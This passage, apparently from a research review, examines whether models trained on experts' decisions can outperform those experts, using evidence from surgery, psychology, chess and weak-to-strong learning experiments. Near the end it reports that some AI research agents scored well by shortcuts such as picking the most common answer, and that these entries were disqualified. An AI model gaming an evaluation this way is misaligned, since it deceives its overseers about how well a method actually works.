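| | Patients | Surgeons right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heart disease | 80 | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Heart disease | 20 | 15 (75%) | 10 (50%) |
| All patients | 100 | 79 (79%) | 82 (82%) |

Replacing the surgeons with the model would produce three more right decisions per 100 patients overall, but five fewer for those with heart disease. If the model were used only for patients without heart disease, and surgeons decided for the rest, 87 of the 100 decisions would be right.

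A subgroup analysis, which compares the model with the surgeons separately in each group, can find this reversal if the study has a trustworthy reference standard and enough patients. With only 20 heart patients, the 25-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points if the two sets of errors are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. If the model is equally good in every group, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

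A subgroup analysis of the letters can't find a group that the letters don't identify. In the frailty example with q at 0.1, the model is right for 70% of all patients and the surgeons for 68.4%. The model is right for none of the frail patients, while the surgeons are right for 18% of them, but an analyst with only the letters couldn't tell which patients were frail.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, searched for groups another way. They found patients whom algorithms couldn't tell apart and checked whether experts could. They compared eight algorithms with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The algorithms and radiologists did about equally well overall, but for 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse. Among these, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients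 without the condition and missed 7% to 27% of those who had it.

All three radiologists beat the algorithms in this group on the study's main measure, a correlation that is zero if every patient gets the same answer. Accuracy was close to a tie, since the reported rates imply that the algorithms were right for 106 of the 148 patients, two of the radiologists for 107 each and the third for 97. Whether the radiologists were better depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case. The reference standard was a majority vote of five other radiologists, so an error that most radiologists share would count as correct. The three radiologists saw only the X-rays, so any advantage came from reading the images differently rather than from unrecorded features.

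### Separating insight from habit

Defenders of pooling can reply that much of the variation between doctors has nothing to do with the patient. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies of such variation. In one, some intensive-care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. In another, surgeons judged the same written cases at different times. They reversed at least 10% of their responses for 17 of the 19 cases, and more than 40% for one case.

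*A computed tomography based survey study* (Pieroh, Hohmann and colleagues, 2022) asked 13 surgeons whether they would operate on 60 pelvic fractures. The surgeons saw only the scans and judged each one three times, at least two weeks apart. Consistency was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.54 between a surgeon's own repeated decisions and 0.42 between different surgeons. Unrecorded features can't explain any of the disagreement, because everyone saw the same scan each time. However, the surgeons couldn't examine the patients, so the study can't show how much of the variation in a real clinic is noise.

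A hospital's labels alone can't settle the matter. In the frailty example, three quite different departments would all wait in 22% of cases:

- **Insight:** every surgeon notices the frailty in the same half of the frail patients, and slips 10% of the time.
- **Habit:** nobody notices frailty, but 15% of the surgeons always prefer to wait, and everyone slips 10% of the time.
- **Slips:** nobody notices frailty, everyone prefers to operate, and everyone slips 22% of the time.

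| | Insight | Habit | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to wait | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Surgeons right | 78% | 61% | 61% |
| Model right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Same surgeon sees a patient twice and decides differently | 18% | 18% | 34% |
| Two surgeons see the same patient and decide differently | 18% | 34% | 34% |

The model outperforms the surgeons in two of these departments and does worse in the third, although it learned from the same mix of decisions in all three. Asking the same surgeon to decide again distinguishes slips from insight and habit, and asking a second surgeon distinguishes insight from habit. Both surgeons need to examine the patient, because a decision based on the letter alone would leave out the information in question. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* recommends that such studies include many clinicians from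 different specialties, and warns against treating the most popular answer as the right one.

Agreement among surgeons who see a patient in person doesn't prove insight, because they might all respond to something noticeable but irrelevant, such as the patient's accent. Patients' outcomes can help rule this out. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They paired patients with the same recorded features and tested whether the doctors' decisions still predicted who did badly. If the doctors use no useful information beyond those features, swapping the two decisions in a pair should be as likely to reduce the number of errors as to increase it.

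The records were the nine inputs to a standard risk score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have added errors. The doctors had usually admitted the right patient in these pairs, so they must have known something that was not in the nine inputs. Yet the score looked better by plain accuracy. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 was right in 79% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it missed 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, while the doctors missed about 1%.

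However, the extra information may have been elsewhere in the medical record, where a language model could read it. The score doesn't include use of blood thinners, for example. The decision to admit may also have affected the outcome, because urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome and admitted patients had more opportunity to receive it. Separate specialists decided on that treatment, and the study counted later readmissions, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The test also measures only risk, so it can't show whether doctors know which patients would benefit from treatment.

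Richer records would help identify what the doctors noticed. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme that used recordings of appointments to measure how often clinicians followed up signs of a problem in a patient's life, and how often they took the problem into account in the care plan. The second rate is a rough real-world counterpart of q. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* describes a randomised trial that added information about such problems to the record before the visit. The information came from a seven-question patient questionnaire and an automatic search for signs such as missed appointments.

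A developer could train one model on the letters alone and another on the letters plus this extra material. If the second model better predicts which patients the surgeons will ask to wait, the surgeons were responding to something in that material. If those patients also do better by waiting, the surgeons were right to respond to it. If the extra material makes no difference, habit becomes a more likely explanation, although the surgeons may still have seen something that neither the questionnaire nor the recording captured.

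## Psychology: statistical models that replace the judge they imitate

If slips cause much of the variation in surgeons' decisions, even a very simple model that imitates them should be able to remove some of that variation. Psychologists tested this idea decades before language models existed, using formulas that add up a few numbers about each case.

### From Meehl to Goldberg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical formulas and concluded that the formulas predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts that about ten years later Meehl could find only one study favouring the clinicians, and that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that study.

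Those formulas had learned from recorded outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, considered what to do when outcomes are missing. A psychologist who takes calls at a suicide prevention centre, for example, only occasionally finds out what happened to a caller. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgments and using it instead of the psychologist.

Suppose a surgeon reads 200 referral letters and scores each patient's need for an operation from 0 to 100. A regression finds the weights for age, pain and muscle weakness that best reproduce those scores. The weighted sum can then score new patients. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping.

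Goldberg tested the method on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Staff had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how psychotic each patient was, using only 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Many clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than any single score. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for their judgment.

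Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average psychologist reached 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Formulas fitted to only half of the patients still beat their psychologists on the other half in 86% of comparisons, and formulas fitted to a tenth of the patients did so on the rest in 72%.

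The formulas did less well against stronger comparators.

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average rating of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple formula derived from diagnoses | 0.44 |

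The formula fitted to everyone's average rating was less accurate than the best psychologist, so it didn't achieve transcendence in Zhang and colleagues' sense. It was also slightly less accurate than the average rating itself, probably because averaging 29 people had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best single formula beat the best psychologist, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without knowing the diagnoses.

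### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained these results with an equation from the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgment. The framework treats a judge as someone who infers a hidden truth from visible cues, such as test scores. The equation is

rₐ = G × Rₛ × Rₑ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²).

All five quantities are correlations:

- **rₐ** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
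- **Rₑ** is how predictable the truth is, measured by how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks it.
- **Rₛ** is the judge's consistency, measured by how closely a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce the judgments.
- **G** is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge's departures from the formula tend to be in the right direction.

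Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) connect two of these terms to recent work on noise in human judgment. They use 1 − Rₑ² to estimate "objective ignorance", the part of the truth that can't be predicted from the cues, and relate Rₛ to the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to another. But a low Rₛ doesn't prove that a judge is erratic. A surgeon who always applies the same complicated rule would also have an Rₛ below 1, because a weighted sum can't fully reproduce that rule.

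The formula always treats the same cues in the same way, so its own consistency is 1. Setting Rₛ to 1 removes the second half of the equation and leaves G × Rₑ as the formula's accuracy. The gain from replacing the judge is therefore

Δ = G × Rₑ − rₐ = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²).

In the last expression, the first part is what the formula gains by being consistent, and the part after the minus sign is what it loses by leaving out everything the judge knows beyond the weighted sum.

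If a surgeon has G = 0.7, Rₛ and Rₑ are both 0.8, and C is zero, the surgeon's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448 and the formula's is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the surgeon also notices frailty, which is not among the cues, and this raises C to 0.3, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108 to the surgeon's accuracy.

| C | Surgeon | Formula | Gain from the formula (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
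| 0 | 0.448 | 0.560 | 0.112 |
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.560 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.560 | −0.068 |

The surgeon becomes more accurate than the formula once C passes about 0.31.

For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Consistency therefore improved the formula's accuracy by about 0.07, but losing the psychologist's extra knowledge reduced it by about 0.05, cancelling most of the gain even though C was small.

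### How large the gain usually is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgments. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

That average mostly describes beginners in laboratories. The gain was 0.11 in the 200 tasks with novices but only 0.01 in the 27 tasks with experts. C was 0.03 for the novices and 0.17 for the experts, which suggests that the experts either combined the cues in ways a weighted sum can't reproduce or used information the researchers hadn't listed. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy on the same cases used to fit them, though they note that only new cases can properly test such a formula.

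*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only tasks that resemble real decisions and left out studies that gave the judges feedback. Its main analysis covered 35 studies, 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. For the 14 medical tasks, the average gain was 0.00.

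Kaufmann and Wittmann count the formulas as more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results shows a gain in only 35. Six show no difference to two decimal places, and 11 show a loss. These are some of the medical results.

| Task | Judges | Reference standard | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probability of coronary artery disease | 9 nuclear medicine physicians | X-ray imaging of the arteries | 0.07 |
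| Judge the state of intensive-care patients' circulation | 123 physicians | Patients' actual state | 0.05 |
| Rate the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsies | 3 pathologists | Months of survival | −0.01 |
| Decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant | 40 family doctors | A guideline expert's decisions | −0.05 |
| Estimate IQ from Rorschach inkblot results | 10 clinicians | IQ test | −0.17 |

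The formulas' loss in the Rorschach task is probably weak evidence of clinical insight. Five students doing the same task beat their formulas by even more (0.19), and in another study of IQ and Rorschach results the formulas won by 0.05. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The Rorschach task had only 30 cases for 10 cues and the antidepressant task 20 for eight, so either result might have gone the other way.

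The Hodgkin's disease result shows that imitating experts can't correct the way they combine their observations, which takes data on outcomes. Dawes reports that the pathologists' overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, so a formula that reproduced those ratings would barely help predict survival. But the pathologists had also recorded individual features of each biopsy, and a formula fitted to survival times found useful information in those features that the pathologists had combined badly in their overall ratings.

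Kaufmann and Wittmann also repeated the analysis with 31 of the studies after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. This raised the average gain from 0.07 to 0.23 and the medical gain from 0.01 to 0.35, so the medical conclusion depends heavily on the correction. Corrected figures estimate the gain with error-free measurements, which no clinic has, so the uncorrected ones are a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

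### Why the reference standard should be objective

In the antidepressant study, the "truth" was the decisions of another person, the guideline expert, so every term in the lens model equation that involves the truth changes meaning. Rₑ becomes how predictable that expert's decisions are, and rₐ becomes agreement with that expert.

C is affected most. Suppose a surgeon and the colleague who supplies the reference standard both avoid operating on smokers, although smoking makes no difference to the result of the operation. If the formula doesn't include smoking as a cue, the surgeon's departures from it will match the colleague's, and C will rise. Researchers would then count a shared error as valid knowledge and might conclude that the surgeon is better than the formula. The habit would add nothing to C if the reference standard were patients' health after a year.

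The meta-analysis fits this explanation but can't confirm it. The average gain was 0.08 with an objective reference standard and 0.03 with a subjective one, but only four tasks had a subjective standard, and the confidence interval for those ran from −0.19 to 0.25. The difference surprised Kaufmann and Wittmann, who had expected judges to do better where objective outcomes let them learn from their mistakes.

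Even a diagnosis in a medical record may not be independent of the cues. Goldberg labels three of the seven patient samples "uncontaminated", presumably because the questionnaire played no part in those patients' diagnoses. In these three samples, the average gains from the formulas were 0.02, 0.10 and −0.07, which is less convincing than the overall result.

### Whether the judge's weights matter

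A formula might outperform the judge it imitates because it captures the judge's expertise without the noise, or simply because it adds up sensible cues the same way every time. To separate these explanations, Dawes and Corrigan replaced the judges' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They generated 10,000 such formulas for each of five studies and also tried giving every cue the same weight.

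| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
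| Values that experimenters gave to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five studies, and equal weights did better in all five. The judges' weights therefore added little or nothing beyond the choice of cues and the direction of each. This can happen because changing the weights often makes little difference to the result. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated cues with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8.

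Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The study compared these overall ratings with formulas that weighted the seven ratings at random, using supervisors' later ratings of job performance to measure accuracy. When every candidate in a dataset got the same random weights, the formulas reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings. When each candidate got new random weights, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range the formulas produced in two of the three datasets. Because the formulas relied on the psychologists' own seven ratings, this is evidence only against how the psychologists combined their impressions.

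How researchers scale the cues can also determine whether a formula beats the judge it imitates. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average and their formulas about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own formula. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and refitted the formulas, after which 72% of the formulas beat their officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone predicted the outcome correctly for 80% of the firms.

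One experiment shows that consistency can help without any expertise. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. They replaced each person's 12 estimates for a city with values from a smooth curve fitted to those estimates. This reduced the average error by 0.75°F, from about 16°F, for people who worked unaided, and by 0.63°F, from about 13°F, for people who could first look at the temperatures of an American city of their choice.

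These improvements were only about 5%. They were largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, and there was no clear improvement for American cities. Averaging each person's estimates for neighbouring months worked about as well as fitting a curve, so the benefit probably came from smoothing out random errors. Smoothing can't correct a misconception: if someone thinks that January is cold in Sydney, a curve fitted to their estimates will also be coldest around January.

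### From formulas to language models

A language model trained on one surgeon's decisions and run at a temperature near zero can improve on that surgeon as a formula can, by leaving out occasional slips. Both still repeat the surgeon's habitual mistakes. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a formula fitted to several judges will repeat their "common misconceptions".

The studies of random weights suggest a control. If a language model beats the surgeons, researchers should also test a sum of a few obvious cues with equal weights. If that sum does as well as the model, the model's success is no evidence that it has learned surgical judgment.

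A language model is less certain to be consistent than a formula is. A large network can memorise a judge's slips, while a formula with 11 weights fitted to hundreds of cases has little room to do so. A letter's writing style changed the answers of the models in Gourabathina and colleagues' study, but it can't change a formula's answer.

The most important difference is that the judges in most of these studies worked from the same short list of numbers as the formula, which left them little opportunity to know anything more. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 and the formula's gain was 0.10 when researchers handed the judges the cues. When the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13 and the gain fell to 0.05. Doctors who see their patients in person, such as the emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study, probably have a C above zero for the same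 reason.

A language model could recover some of what a formula loses. It can read details in a letter that nobody has turned into a number, and it can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as treating weakness as urgent only when it is recent. With a formula, both would count towards the surgeon's C. But the model could also learn the surgeon's complicated mistakes, and it can't use features that the letter leaves out.

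The evidence also concerns judgments more than treatment decisions. Correlation measures how well a judge orders patients and spaces their scores. If a surgeon overestimates every patient's need for an operation by 20 points, rₐ is the same as it would be without the error, but the surgeon would operate on many more people. A formula fitted to that surgeon's scores would also overestimate by 20 points.

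## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Goldberg had to score his psychologists against diagnoses by hospital staff, which could be wrong. Chess avoids this problem because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and chess programs that play better than any human can estimate how good each move was. Researchers can therefore check whether a model trained on people's moves plays better than they do.

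### Chess models that outplayed the players they copied

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion chess games people played on Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated below 1000, another on those below 1300 and a third on those below 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, very few for a language model. It read games as strings of characters and learned to predict the next character, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each string ended with the game's result, but the model learned to predict the players' moves whether they won or lost.

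Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each of three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of around 1450, and the model capped at 1300 reached around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000.

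These ratings are indirect because Zhang and colleagues rated the three Stockfish levels by having them play bots rather than people. That adds roughly 50 points of uncertainty, far too little to explain a 450-point lead.

### Why a few positions made the difference

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at near-zero temperature. For each of its moves, they drew another 100 moves from the same model at a temperature of 1, each roughly like asking a randomly chosen player for a move. They then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

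| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain was about two percentage points, but lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions and raised the chance of winning by more than five points in some. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak players choosing reasonable moves for much of the game and then blundering, with different players blundering in different ways. In one of their examples, only one move avoids a heavy loss of material. The model sometimes plays a losing move at a high temperature but chooses the right one at a low temperature.

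The model made about 38 moves per game, so a small average gain per move could add up to a much higher rating. A referral usually involves only one decision, so gains would not add up in the same way. The closest equivalent for a surgical model is therefore the rise in first-choice moves from 22.6% to 29.6%, which is much less dramatic than a gain of 450 rating points. The model also remained a weak player that Stockfish's lowest level would usually beat.

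### The model that did not exceed its cap

The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. If so, removing random mistakes would help much less at 1500.

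They measured how varied the players' moves were in about 3,000 positions for each rating cap, using only positions with more than 100 recorded moves in the data. They used entropy, as in the study of physicians' disagreements, but divided it by log₂ n for a position with n legal moves, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The result is 0.2 if players split evenly between two of 32 legal moves, and 1 if they spread evenly over all 32. The average was highest for the games capped at 1000 and lowest for those capped at 1500, which fits the explanation.

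But the evidence is thin. Positions that recur so often come mainly from the openings and endings of games, so the measure misses most of the middle, where almost every position is unique. It also counts variety among good moves, but voting helps more when the players make different mistakes. The failure may also have a simpler explanation. A rating of about 1500 could be the best that a model this small can achieve without being given the board position, whichever players' games it is trained on.

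An earlier project gives this alternative some support. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes models that imitate players at particular levels, up to 1900, and each one plays above the level it was trained on. Lichess compares playing against the 1100 model to facing a committee of 1100-rated players. If the mistakes of 1900-rated players still cancel out, a lack of variety among players below 1500 is a less convincing explanation. However, Maia uses a different kind of network, so the results aren't directly comparable.

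In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence that variety among the experts matters. Five artificial experts labelled 10,000 cases, one expert per case, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. The model trained on their labels beat the best of the five when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

### Simulated experts with known gaps

Abreu and colleagues invented both the facts and the experts, so they could decide in advance which mistakes the experts would make. This is impossible with real chess players. They took the structure of a real database and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. The simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this fictional world, and a language model learned from these paragraphs.

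In the test of removing individual errors, each expert had the right answer for a random share of the facts and a wrong answer of the right type, such as a different country, for the rest. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

As with Guan and colleagues' corrupted digits, this worked because the wrong answers were scattered, which can't happen when there are only two options.

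Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects to test whether a model can outperform the experts by relying on the right one for each subject. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one set of runs and 10% in another. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

These conditions were favourable because, even at the loosest setting, experts wrote down every fact in a subject they knew fully but only 20% of the facts in a subject they knew nothing about. Surgeons can't avoid unfamiliar cases as easily, since every patient referred to them needs a decision.

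The third route, combining facts known to different experts, worked less well. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger model 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to a single expert, then asked about combinations of facts from different experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, although it could recall nearly all the single facts. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%.

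Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. In the earlier example of two drugs, the model would name the enzyme first. Each step is then something that one of the experts knew, so the task becomes closer to selection. The simulated experts made no errors in this experiment, so even 60% is an optimistic estimate of how well a model would combine the advice of real specialists.

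### How much a noisy label is worth

Guan and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure the effect of wrong labels. A network misread 1.01% of new images after training on correct labels, 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Each mislabeled image kept the same wrong label throughout training, so the network could not average out the error by seeing the image again and had to learn from similar images.

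They also estimated how many correct labels a set of noisy ones is worth. With K equally common answers, and labels that are right with probability a and otherwise wrong at random, each label carries this much information about the truth:

I = log K + a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(K − 1)).

When labels for the ten digits are 20% correct, the mutual information I between a label and the true digit is 0.044, compared with 2.30 for perfect labels (using natural logarithms). By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones. In the experiment, about 1,000 correct labels gave results similar to those from the 60,000 noisy ones.

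The same formula applies to a choice between operating and waiting. If surgeons are right 80% of the time and their errors are random, each decision carries about 28% of the information in a correct answer, so 1,000 decisions carry roughly as much information as 280 correct answers. The formula doesn't apply to errors that surgeons share.

The study's medical experiment used the eye doctors' inconsistent gradings described earlier. The doctors had graded 126,522 retinal photographs on a five-point scale for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists set the grades for the test images by discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

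A network trained on the doctors' average opinion gave the wrong grade for 23.83% of the test images. Predicting each doctor's grade separately and averaging the predictions reduced this to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.58%. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not reduce it further. Guan and colleagues expected varying the weights to help more if the doctors had differed more in ability and working conditions.

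More detailed labels helped too. When the only question was whether a patient had at least moderate disease, a network trained on all five grades was wrong in 9.92% of cases, compared with 11.27% for one trained only on the yes-or-no answer. A hospital might similarly learn more from how strongly a surgeon favours an operation than from the decision alone.

The study compared the retinal networks only with one another, so it doesn't show that the retinal network was better than the doctors who labelled its training images. The digit experiment did show that a student can outperform its teacher, but the label errors in that experiment were artificial and random.

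### Learning from a weaker model

Real errors are rarely random. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a more realistic kind by using a weak language model as the teacher of a stronger one. Their experiment at OpenAI, which the theory section mentioned briefly, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new cases, and train a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
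3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right in 70% of cases, the student in 80% and the ceiling model in 90%, the recovered share is 0.5. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The share doesn't show how large the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model is. It is also 0.5 when the teacher is right in 88% of cases, the student in 89% and the ceiling model in 90%.

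Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students recovered only about 10%.

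The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a different teacher and student. The student beat its teacher on all 21 sets of questions that left room for improvement. The basic effect is therefore well established, at least for questions of this kind.

### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues found that student models agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers, so the students had copied errors, though larger students copied fewer.

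Training for too long made the student copy more of the teacher's errors. On the language questions, stopping when the student scored highest against the correct answers recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the teacher's labels, but a developer without the correct answers couldn't have identified that stopping point.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the typical recovered share on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it didn't help on every task, and EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit with smaller models. Most of the other changes EleutherAI tried, such as discarding suspicious labels, also failed to help consistently.

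A model trained on surgeons' decisions may be less likely to outperform its teachers than one trained on a small language model's answers. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate, because those models will have learned a great deal about how people behave. A model that has read many doctors' notes may already represent their habits well, while a small model's odd mistakes are unfamiliar to it. They also note that the models they trained on a weaker model's answers had already been exposed to human-level answers in pretraining. A surgical model would have that advantage only where the medical literature is better than the surgeons' decisions.

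In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) mathematically divide a teacher's errors into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it can't represent and filters out. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two hypothetical cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on which part contains the larger errors.

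Suppose one surgeon makes mistakes when tired and another operates too readily on older patients. The letters give the patient's age but not the surgeon's tiredness, so a model would learn the second surgeon's errors and filter out most of the first's. The first surgeon's decisions could therefore be better training data, even if that surgeon is less accurate. But the model would also filter out a surgeon's correct responses to frailty that the letters don't mention.

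### Why the researchers still needed correct answers

Li and Cai prove that a hospital cannot, in general, work out from the surgeons' decisions alone whether training on them will help, even with unlimited unlabelled cases. They construct two worlds with identical cases, teachers' labels and trained students, but different correct answers. The student trained on the first teacher's labels decides better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Their proofs cover students that respond linearly to labels, which excludes full training of a language model, but there is no reason to expect a more complicated student to recover the missing information.

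More labels from the same source don't solve the problem either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a base model trained briefly on weak labels. In its mathematical framework, the trained model can fail to approach the truth however much data it gets, because both the base model and the labels are biased.

Such biases are likely in medicine. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that teachers and unlabelled data often share misleading patterns linked to demographic groups or to how the data were collected. For instance, if a hospital uses a portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients, a model could learn to treat the scanner type as a reason not to operate. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that wrong labels given with high confidence do the most damage when the new cases differ from the training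 cases. Its method learns which labels to trust.

Good methods for choosing among labels can make a large difference. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%. One of their methods estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each case and relied more on the student's judgment where an error seemed likely.

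In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI researchers could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. The 97% therefore shows what a student can learn from a weak teacher when scores based on the correct answers guide the choice of training method. Some of the AI researchers found ways to score well without using the teacher, for example by picking the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified these entries, but a hospital that judged its model only by agreement with the surgeons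 might not notice a similar shortcut.

### What carries over to patient care

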